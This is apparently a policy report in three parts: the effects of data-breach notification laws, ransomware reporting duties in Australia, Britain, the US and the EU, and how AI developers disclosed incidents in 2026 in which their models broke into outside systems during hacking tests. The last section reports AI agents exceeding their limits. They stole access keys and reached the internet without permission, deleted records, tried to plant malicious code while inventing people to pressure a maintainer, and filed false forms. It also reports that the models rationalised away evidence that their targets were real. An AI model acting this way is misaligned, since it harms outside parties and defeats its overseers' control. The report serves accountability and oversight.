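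Neither a basic duty to tell consumers about breaches nor a right for consumers to sue had much effect on complaints. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator reduced complaints by about 10%, while laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased them by about 4%. Perhaps people overlooked important letters among trivial ones, but the extra letters may instead have prompted more victims to complain.

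Kesari's results suggest that notifying regulators matters more than notifying individuals, which would count against the European proposal to send regulators fewer reports. But this is one study, and states that added a duty to notify regulators may also have tightened enforcement in other ways. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of breach disclosure laws "far from settled". It quotes Telang, who helped produce the 6% estimate, as writing that there is little evidence either way.

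Breach notices can prevent only some identity crime. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) attributes 10% of recent identity compromises to breaches, down from 14% the year before. Scams in which victims gave away their details accounted for 36%, and access to a victim's phone or computer for 27%. The centre, an American nonprofit that helps victims, may be undercounting the compromises that began with a breach, because a scammer who knows a victim's bank and date of birth may have got them from stolen records.

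### Whether people learn of a breach and act

Many people don't know about the breaches that exposed their data. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, showed 413 people up to three breaches each that had exposed their email addresses and other details. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches. Some of the companies may have had no legal duty to notify them, and some participants may have forgotten a notice, so the figure doesn't measure how often legally required notices fail. But it suggests that people who rely on companies to tell them about breaches will not learn of many of them.

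People who remember a notice often act on it. For *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) surveyed American adults for the research organisation RAND. Of those who recalled a notice from the previous year, 62% said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, a service that warns people when somebody opens an account in their name. Of the same group, 44% already knew about the breach before they received the notice.

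Older figures that Romanosky and colleagues collected are less encouraging. When the data broker ChoicePoint notified 163,000 people of a breach, fewer than 10% took up free monitoring. In another study, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. The RAND survey's figure is probably higher partly because people who threw a letter away unread wouldn't remember it.

These surveys depend on what people say they did. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used records of the passwords that 249 volunteers actually typed. Sixty-three of them had accounts on sites that had announced a breach. Of these 63, a third changed their password on the breached site, and only 13% did so within three months. Few changed the same or a similar password on other sites, where a thief would be likely to try it. The sample is small, but the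 result is probably closer to normal behaviour than survey answers are.

None of this research measures whether the people who acted avoided a loss. Credit monitoring, which breached companies usually offer, alerts customers to misuse only after it has begun. A credit freeze, which stops lenders from checking a person's credit file, can prevent a thief from opening an account in that person's name.

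### What the notices leave out

American breach notices have become much less informative about how attacks happen. Only 24% of those issued in the first half of 2026 gave any details of the attack, the lowest share on record, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026) reported that the share was 30% in 2025 and that nearly every company gave details not long ago. The centre's president, James Lee, said the state laws designed to inform and protect people "simply do not work".

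The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A patient would freeze her credit whether the thieves used a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, so the decline is better evidence that the laws fail other companies and researchers than that they fail the people who get the letters.

Legal caution probably explains much of the decline, since the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed often kept investigators' findings out of writing. The law also requires little detail. In California, a notice must include a general description of what happened, and a sentence saying that an unauthorised person gained access to the company's network may be enough.

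Recipients have more reason to complain about how companies describe the danger and what to do about it. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. Many played down the chance that the reader was affected, or made it hard to judge. They often buried advice in long paragraphs and seldom indicated which steps were urgent or would help most. HIPAA and the GDPR require plain language, and California prescribes headings such as "What You Can Do", but companies can still write vaguely under those headings.

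The laws have increased public knowledge of breaches. The US health department publishes every reported breach that affects 500 or more people, and some states publish the notices they receive. Recorded breaches rose as the laws spread, largely because companies had to disclose incidents they could previously have hidden. Romanosky and colleagues did not judge the laws by the number of breaches, because a successful disclosure law would have appeared to increase crime.

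Even this public record can mislead. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 471.2 million "victim notices" in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Canvas break-in accounted for 275 million of them, but that figure came from the attackers, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes that nobody has independently verified it. Without the Canvas break-in, the total would be 196 million.

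### How companies respond

Customers and investors often punish companies only lightly for breaches, although supporters of breach laws expect companies to improve their security to avoid embarrassment and lost business. Romanosky and colleagues review one study which found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. Another study they review found that companies' sales rose after a security breach, compared with those of companies that hadn't had one. In the RAND survey, only 11% of people who recalled a notice had stopped dealing with the company.

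In 2007 TJ Maxx, an American chain of discount shops, disclosed a breach in which thieves had taken more than 47 million customer records. It put the cost at $178 million. A year later its quarterly profit was up 47%, but the cost was still large enough to have justified better security beforehand if its managers had thought such a breach likely.

Companies seem to have spent more on security after the laws passed, according to research from 2007 that Romanosky and colleagues cite. There is little evidence on how much of the increase was because of the laws, or on how many breaches the spending prevented. The exemption for encrypted data gives companies a clear reason to encrypt, since they can lose an encrypted laptop without having to notify anyone. But Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used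 encryption. Losses through internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does not prevent fraud by an employee who is allowed to read the files, and a hospital may become careless about equipment if it believes the data is safe.

Regulators punish companies for reporting breaches late, sometimes heavily. Uber hid its 2016 breach for about a year, and in 2018 paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Most penalties are far smaller. Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, paid $475,000 in 2017 for telling 836 patients more than a month late that some of their records were missing. That is about $570 per patient, a strong incentive if regulators catch most offenders. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late, a trivial sum for a company with billions in annual revenue. These cases do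 not show how many companies notify late or never, because regulators can punish only those they catch.

### Do too many notices make people ignore them?

Fred Cate, a law professor whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, has argued that people who receive too many notices will stop paying attention. Even without the Canvas figure, the Identity Theft Resource Center's count for half a year comes to more than one notice for every two Americans. Cate also argues that "if we think breaches really cause harm, then notices are too little", and that if breaches are harmless, the notices waste money.

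The evidence that repetition itself causes people to ignore notices is indirect. Romanosky and colleagues found that the benefit faded within about eighteen months of a law taking effect, and suggest that consumers may have become desensitised. Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches also fits this explanation. Mayer and colleagues' participants, however, had never heard of most of the breaches that affected them, so for them the problem was too few notices or notices that never reached them. A better test would follow the same people over time to see whether they respond less to the tenth letter than to the first.

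Many people may also ignore notices because they have little to gain by acting on them. iTnews gives the chance of becoming a victim of identity theft because of a breach as about 2%, and the average consumer victim in 2005 lost $422. A recipient could therefore expect to save at most about $8 by taking precautions, which may not be worth an hour on the phone to credit agencies. But thieves stole an average of $6,383 per victim, and banks and shops bore most of that loss. If their losses are included, the precautions would be worth up to $128. Ignoring the letter may therefore be sensible for the recipient even when society would be better off if she acted on it. Precautions are probably worth more to somebody whose social security number or medical records have been stolen, since the risk is probably higher and the harm may last longer.

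One remedy is to send fewer notices about breaches that pose little danger. Kesari's results support this, but a harm test lets a company with a strong incentive to stay silent decide whether it must notify people. HIPAA's approach is better because it requires the organisation to justify not doing so. Requiring companies to tell a regulator about breaches they consider harmless would also discourage self-serving judgements, though it would add paperwork.

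Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, ran an experiment with 1,386 people whose passwords had been exposed. Some received a warning about what could happen, some instructions for changing the password, and some both. People who received both were more likely to change their passwords than people who received neither, but the effect was small.

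Companies could often do more by protecting people without waiting for them to act. A website can cancel every exposed password, and a bank can replace every stolen card number. But a company can't freeze a customer's credit or warn her family about a likely scam, so after some breaches her protection will always depend on her reading the letter.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful study would compare people caught in the same breach who were told about it at different times. Companies often mail millions of letters in batches over several weeks. If the order is unrelated to anyone's risk, researchers could match the mailing dates to bank and credit records and see whether people who were told earlier lost less. The study would need the kind of identity theft data that banks would have to release for research under a proposal Romanosky and colleagues supported. Companies could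 also randomly vary the wording of real letters and count how many recipients of each version froze their credit.

Researchers could measure the effect on companies by using HIPAA's 500-patient threshold for publication. A hospital must write to its patients whether a breach affects 490 or 510 of them, but only the larger breach appears on the health department's public list. If publicity improves security, hospitals just above the threshold should have fewer breaches in later years than those just below it. Researchers would first have to check for unusually many breaches just below 500, since hospitals might undercount to stay off the list.

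The European proposal would allow a test of whether reports to regulators protect people. If the reporting threshold rises, authorities could compare random samples of the internal breach records that the GDPR already requires companies to keep, from before and after the change. More wrongly classified breaches or weaker security afterwards would suggest that the reports had helped. If neither changed, and people who received early letters lost less money, the letters would account for more of the benefit than Kesari's results suggest.

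## What laws requiring reports of ransomware attacks have achieved

Governments have published little evidence that making victims report ransomware attacks works. Australia has required many businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025. It received 94 reports in the first eight months, and nobody knows how many payments went unreported. Britain announced a broader duty on 3 December 2026, but it is not yet law. The United States has spent more than four years writing the detailed rule for a duty that Congress created in 2022. These laws mostly do not directly help the patients, customers and suppliers whom an attack harms.

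### Reports of ransom payments in Australia

Australia's duty to report applies to businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million and to companies responsible for critical infrastructure. It covers payments rather than attacks, so a victim that refuses to pay doesn't have to report, according to the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. A victim that pays must tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber intelligence agency, within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the business pays or learns that somebody else has paid on its behalf, according to the law firm MinterEllison. Payments of any size count, as do services, gifts or data given to the criminals.

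Officials may use a report only for purposes listed in the Cyber Security Act 2024, such as helping the victim respond, according to the Department of Home Affairs, which enforces the duty to report. They can't use it to enforce most other civil laws against the business, but they can use it to investigate a crime, which could include paying a group under sanctions. A separate law gives businesses that report an incident voluntarily similar protection from regulators, according to IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC*.

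According to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026), 75 businesses above the turnover threshold reported a payment in the eight months to January 2026, between seven and 13 a month. Critical infrastructure companies made another 19 reports. The department expects the numbers to rise as businesses become familiar with the duty to report, which suggests that it thinks some payments went unreported.

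Figures from elsewhere give very different estimates of how many businesses paid. Suppose 100,000 Australian businesses exceed the threshold. Meurs and colleagues estimated that ransomware hit 0.6% of medium-sized Dutch companies a year. If the Australian rate is the same and a quarter of victims pay, about 100 businesses would have paid in eight months, and the 75 reports would cover most of them. But in Sophos's survey of 5,000 organisations, about 11% (530) said how much they had paid in the previous year. At that rate, about 7,000 Australian businesses would have paid in eight months, and the reports would cover about 1% of them. The estimate of 100 is probably closer to the truth, partly because Sophos surveyed only organisations with at least 100 employees, while a business with a turnover of A$3 million may have a dozen.

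The maximum fine for failing to report is A$19,800, and the department moved from raising awareness to enforcement only in January 2026. For a business that thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most about A$4,000. That might still be enough to make it report, because a confidential report that regulators can't use against it harms a business far less than a public announcement, unless the business committed a crime by paying the ransom.

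The reports are valuable because they cover victims that pay, who mostly don't appear on leak sites. Few victims would therefore be on both lists, so researchers can't estimate total payments by comparing the two. They would need another list of victims that paid, such as one from insurance claims. The law also restricts what officials may disclose about individual payments, so the public knows roughly how many businesses paid but not how much the criminals received.

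### Britain's plan

Britain intends to require reports of ransomware attacks, whether or not the victim pays. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told Parliament in a written statement on 3 December that medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The government also intends to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. It plans to put both measures in a National Security Bill, so Parliament could still change them.

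The plan is weaker than earlier versions. In early 2025 the government consulted on a duty covering every organisation and individual. According to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 63% of respondents agreed with that option, more than agreed with any narrower duty, and 41% agreed with keeping reports voluntary. These figures are weak evidence of British opinion, because only 233 people and organisations completed the survey and they chose to take part. They are even weaker evidence that a duty would work, although 79% of respondents thought a universal one would help the government understand the threat.

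The government has probably excluded most victims by limiting the duty to medium and large organisations. In the Dutch estimates, companies with 50 or fewer employees suffered 88% of attacks on businesses. That figure is unreliable, but even its lower limit is about four-fifths of attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) nevertheless promises that the duty will ensure "all cases of ransomware are logged with the Government". The duty would cover a larger share of financial losses than of attacks, since attacks on large companies usually cost more.

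There are reasons to exempt small firms. Some respondents thought it unrealistic to expect individuals to comply, and a small business in the middle of an attack may have nobody free to fill in a form. The government will encourage small businesses to report voluntarily, and specialist police officers can help those that do. It will also spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre. This help may persuade more of them to report than a legal duty would.

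The government also left out a plan to make victims in sectors not covered by the payment ban tell officials before they paid, which would have let officials block payments that would breach sanctions. Only 47% of respondents supported the broadest version. Some asked how long officials would take to decide, an urgent question for a company that can't operate until it recovers its files. In April 2026, WiredGov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* argued that Britain needed accredited responders who could work with the government and move as quickly as the criminals. Under the new plan, victims will disclose a payment only after making it, when the police may be able to trace the money but can no longer stop it.

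The payment ban could discourage honest reports. According to *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026), the ban will also apply when criminals only threaten to publish data, and organisations that break it will face fines. A council that paid secretly to protect the records of children in its care would incriminate itself by reporting the payment. The Cabinet Office's announcement includes no safe harbour. The government could protect what victims disclose about the attack while still punishing the payment, but a council that had paid might then leave the payment out of its report.

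The ban also seems unlikely to deter attacks. Some of the 38 participants at a RUSI workshop in early 2025 pointed out that most attackers take whatever victims they can find rather than targeting Britain in particular. British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total, so the lost income would hurt criminal groups little. Martin reports that the government won't publish a full list of the critical infrastructure companies the ban covers, so attackers may not know which companies are barred from paying.

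### The unfinished American rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has not yet produced any compulsory reports. Congress left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which published a proposed rule in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations.

CISA has missed every date set for the final rule. The law required it by October 2025, but CISA postponed it to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). In February 2026 CISA announced public meetings on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. A lapse in its parent department's funding delayed the meetings until June. By July CISA expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*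 (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Such reviews often take only a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but this one was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Companies have used the delay to ask for a narrower rule. According to Mascellino, many comments on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, require less paperwork and fit the rule more closely with other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). The draft is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much CISA has conceded.

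Since November 2026, CISA's voluntary reporting form has asked whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It describes attackers' behaviour using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. If several hospitals describe the same technique in the same words, analysts can more easily recognise a single campaign and warn others. But because organisations choose whether to report, analysts can't use the reports to tell how common a technique is.

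### Investors and essential services

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents took effect for most listed companies in December 2023. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If so, the company must file a public statement within four business days of that decision, describing the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company.

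Some early filings gave investors little useful information. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used the new form to announce that Russian hackers had read employees' emails, and each said the incident had not materially affected its operations. That May a senior SEC official asked companies to use the form only for incidents they had found to be material and to announce others under a different heading. Companies had apparently disclosed too much because they were afraid of reporting late, so investors could no longer assume that a filing meant a serious incident.

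Reporting quickly can also lead to mistakes. When ransomware hit Change Healthcare in February 2024, its owner, UnitedHealth, told investors the next day that it suspected hackers linked to a foreign state. A week later it confirmed that a criminal ransomware group was responsible. Investors still learned promptly that a large part of the American medical payment system was down, about five months before the company began writing to patients.

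The European Union's NIS2 directive covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and some smaller ones. They must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under NIS2, reporting an incident must not in itself increase the organisation's liability. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so. Europe therefore had no uniform system to evaluate in the directive's first years.

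### Can attackers exploit disclosure laws?

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, reported one of its own victims, MeridianLink, to the SEC. The group had listed MeridianLink, which sells software to lenders, on its leak site. It then posted images of a complaint it said it had filed, which accused the company of failing to disclose the attack within four days. The SEC's new rule was a month from taking effect, and even under that rule the four days would have run from when MeridianLink decided the attack was material. MeridianLink said it had contained the incident quickly and had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its main systems.

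The complaint therefore had little legal force, but it could still frighten a company with something to hide. Banking associations cited this kind of extortion when they asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the rule. One case does not show that the tactic is common or makes victims pay, and criminals could already threaten to tell a victim's customers or the press.

A legal duty to report attacks gives attackers leverage mainly over victims that have broken it, since a criminal can't usefully threaten to report an attack that the company has already reported. Confidential reporting reduces this leverage more than public reporting does, because a company can report early without alerting its customers or other attackers. Lawmakers could reduce it further by letting victims report late without a fine for a short period.

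Britain's payment ban could give criminals more leverage than a reporting duty does. A hospital that paid secretly would give the attackers proof that it had broken the law, and they could demand more money to keep quiet. Prompt reporting would remove that threat only if the hospital could report without facing a heavy penalty.

### Whether agencies use what they receive

Healey's complaint that governments demand reports before deciding what to do with them applies less to Australia, which has stated its aims. The Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware and Cyber Extortion Incident Reporting* lists a clearer picture of the threat, better support for victims, disruption of criminal groups and stronger national defences. The 94 reports contribute to the first aim. The counts became public after the security company Secolve made a freedom of information request and iTnews asked for newer figures.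 The counts do not show how many victims received help or whether the reports led to any arrests.

CISA may struggle to use a large increase in reports. It still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). An agency short of analysts could receive a hospital's report within 72 hours and not read it until the same criminals had attacked ten more hospitals. New staff could solve that problem. Software can also sort reports that use standard terms, but a person still has to check each warning before it goes out.

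When the police obtain decryption keys, as they did in the LockBit takedown, they can more easily offer them to victims they already know about from reports. A report filed within 72 hours could also help investigators trace a ransom before the criminals cash it out. Agencies often can't publicise this work without revealing their methods, so outsiders can't easily tell whether reports were used in secret or never read.

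### What people affected by an attack receive

Most of these laws leave notices to privacy law, which usually applies only when an attack exposes personal data.

| Duty | Position in late 2026 | What people affected by an attack receive |
|---|---|---|
| Australian payment reports | In force since 30 May 2025 | Nothing directly |
| British attack reports | Announced on 3 December, not yet law | Nothing directly |
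| CIRCIA | Final rule under White House review on 10 November | Nothing directly, though CISA may warn other possible victims |
| SEC rule | Took effect in December 2023 | A public filing written for investors |
| NIS2 | National laws due by October 2024 | Where appropriate, notice of incidents likely to disrupt a service they use |

NIS2 does the most for affected parties, because it might require a hospital to tell its patients about an attack that would disrupt their treatment, even if nobody had stolen their records. But the requirement applies only "where appropriate", which gives the hospital some discretion, and it does not cover people who do not use the hospital's services.

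Businesses can also be left uninformed. Criminals stole commercially sensitive pricing details belonging to customers of the software company Klue, and much of this information was not personal data. A customer in that position would have to rely on its contract or the supplier's goodwill to find out, even if the supplier had reported the attack to every government agency that asked. A simple remedy would be to make agencies check whether each report names other organisations at risk and, if so, require the victim to inform those organisations.

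### Evidence that a reporting duty works

Authorities would first need to measure how many victims comply. Once Britain's reporting duty begins, the police could confirm which medium and large British organisations named on leak sites were really attacked, then publish the share of those that reported within 72 hours. This would mostly measure compliance among victims that refused to pay. For victims that paid, the police could check reports against the names in records seized from criminals, as they could have done with those seized from LockBit.

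Australia's move to enforce its reporting duty in January 2026 offers another test of compliance. If reports rise sharply but insurers see no increase in ransom claims, many businesses had probably been ignoring the duty. If claims rise too, attacks or payments have probably become more common. Without the insurers' figures, the government might mistake an increase in attacks for better compliance.

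To show how useful reports are, agencies could publish how many warnings they sent because of a report, how long each took and how many recipients then found an intruder. They could also publish how many victims recovered files with official help. Low numbers would be as informative as high ones, and none of these totals would identify a victim.

It is harder to show that a duty to report reduces harm. In Australia, only businesses with turnovers above A$3 million must report a ransom payment, so insurers could compare clients just above and just below that threshold. If the duty discourages payment, those above the threshold should pay less often after an attack. But larger businesses reported only about nine payments a month nationwide, and few of them will have been close to the threshold, so the comparison would probably need many years of claims.

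## What AI developers disclosed when their models broke into outside systems in 2026

During tests in 2026, AI models from at least four developers broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell. Where the dates are public, they contacted the organisations within a few weeks of discovering the break-ins, and in July within days. Discovering them took much longer, up to seven months in one case, and a developer that never searched its records would not have found any to disclose.

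### Who knew, and when

Several of these cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. Another happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was running its own tests.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | Who found it first |
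|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two; the third by 9 September | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: a website, in Irregular's test | Unclear | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Irregular told OpenAI |
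| Meta: an outside service | Unclear | Late July, according to Irregular | Unclear | First week of August | Irregular, by its own account |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, according to Irregular | Unclear | 18 September | Irregular, by its own account |
| AISI: people and organisations online | 25–28 July | 28 July (AISI); 3 August (OpenAI) | By 4 August | 4 August | AISI |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

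### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face had already shut the intruder out when it announced the breach on 16 July, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agent was responsible. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity by the company's own agents. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about stolen access keys they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI realised its own models were the intruder. OpenAI therefore told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, a week after the break-in ended.

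It is harder to say when OpenAI first knew something was wrong. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected software and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

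There was no break-in at Hugging Face to disclose in June, so these warnings matter more for prevention than for notice. But they would complicate any law with a deadline that runs from discovery, because the law would have to specify whether discovery happens when an engineer sees something odd, when the staff on call trace it, or when a manager understands it.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and a few more accounts in other tests. It was notifying the companies that run the services, so account holders might have to rely on those companies to tell them. According to the August technical report, agents had also used some Hugging Face users' exposed access keys in May, in work unrelated to the July break-in.

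### How one search led to four companies

Anthropic's case is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because nobody had complained. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and it reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began on Thursday 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and contacted the three organisations and Irregular the following Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out without the search.

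The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to name the organisations. Withholding the names may protect the organisations from other attackers, but their customers will hear nothing unless the organisations choose to tell them or are legally required to. In one case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

The count of three may also have left out some affected parties. One model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In July, Anthropic did not say who owned the other 14 or whether it had contacted the owners. In September it wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", but that includes those owners only if Anthropic counts them as affected.

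The July search had also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found transcripts of a January break-in that the search had skipped. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and this found no further cases as serious as the first four. Anthropic disclosed the January case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

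All four break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, whose test systems were connected to the internet by mistake. The same fault affected its other clients. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 4 August and said the affected parties had been told. Meta confirmed its own case the same week. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May.

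Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of who told whom. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July, and that neither company had known about the fault before Anthropic's search. Both accounts can be true if Irregular heard about the fault from Anthropic, checked its other tests, and then warned OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular could settle the question by publishing the date it told each developer and saying whether it had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted it.

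On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If it had told every relevant developer in late July, it already knew that Google was affected. Client confidentiality may explain its silence, but the public list of affected developers was missing at least one name for the next six weeks.

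Irregular also played down the incidents, stressing in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that they did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of one model going to "extensive lengths" to carry out its attack.

Constantin argues that the public saw four developers losing control of four models when much of the problem was one supplier's mistake. Separate announcements over seven weeks made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was more useful to count the failures by developer, which gives four, or by cause, which gives one.

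### The British institute's test

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking test 122 times on several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

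AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre were briefed that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, the day before AISI published its account.

AISI also told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing. GitHub helped notify the users the agent had contacted. This is a practical way to reach people whom a tester knows only by username. The notice was useful even to users who had already spotted the malicious code, since they probably could not have known that it came from an AI agent in a government test.

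### Visa applications to the State Department

Anthropic took longer to disclose the visa applications than the break-ins, although the applications did much less damage. A model under test had submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). An official said the State Department's systems had not been compromised.

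Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, at least eight days later. In July it had taken three days, including a weekend, to contact the organisations its models had broken into. It may have taken longer with the applications because it needed time to trace them or thought them less urgent.

Anthropic's September search of 481 million transcripts should make outsiders cautious about its claim to have found no other serious cases. By then, a model had already filed the visa forms and sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The search may not have included the relevant transcripts, or the reviewer may have seen them and judged them minor. The State Department and the police did not hear about these incidents until October.

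The public still knows only part of what happened. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had tried to get into "a range of government websites". Anthropic published its own account on 9 October, but Curi and colleagues found no details in it about the other agencies.

In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". It called notification "not optional" for all AI companies, but did not say what would happen to a company that notified no one. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revised its testing process by early December.

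### How the first accounts changed

OpenAI did not at first say what data its agents had reached or how long they had access, as The Record noted. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report on the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. It included the missed warnings from May and June, which Axios made the focus of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some questions were still unanswered after the report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

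Anthropic's first account was quick but partly wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models, which had been told they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

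That is a reasonable defence of an early notice, since a company can correct it later. It is a weaker defence of the comparison in the same post, where Anthropic listed four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including the diagnosis it later withdrew.

Anthropic's description of the damage also changed. In July, it wrote that one of its models had "obtained access" to a database. In September, it wrote that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have told the affected company about the deletions privately in July. If it did not, the company would have had no reason to check its backups for missing records and might have wrongly decided that it had nothing to tell its users.

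### How voluntary the disclosures were

The disclosures are evidence in favour of a voluntary system. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in although California's AI law did not require the company to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which gave them evidence they could use to sue Anthropic.

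OpenAI's announcement also led to Anthropic's search, which probably led Irregular to warn three other developers. A law that only made companies report incidents they already knew about would not have required any of those searches. Anthropic's search depended on the announcement being public, because a confidential report to a regulator would have reached Anthropic only if the regulator passed it on.

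Anthropic wrote privately to the organisations within three days. A company that plans to announce a break-in has a strong reason to warn the victim first, since the victim might otherwise read about it in the news. If that was Anthropic's main reason, developers are less likely to tell organisations harmed in incidents that are too dull or embarrassing to announce.

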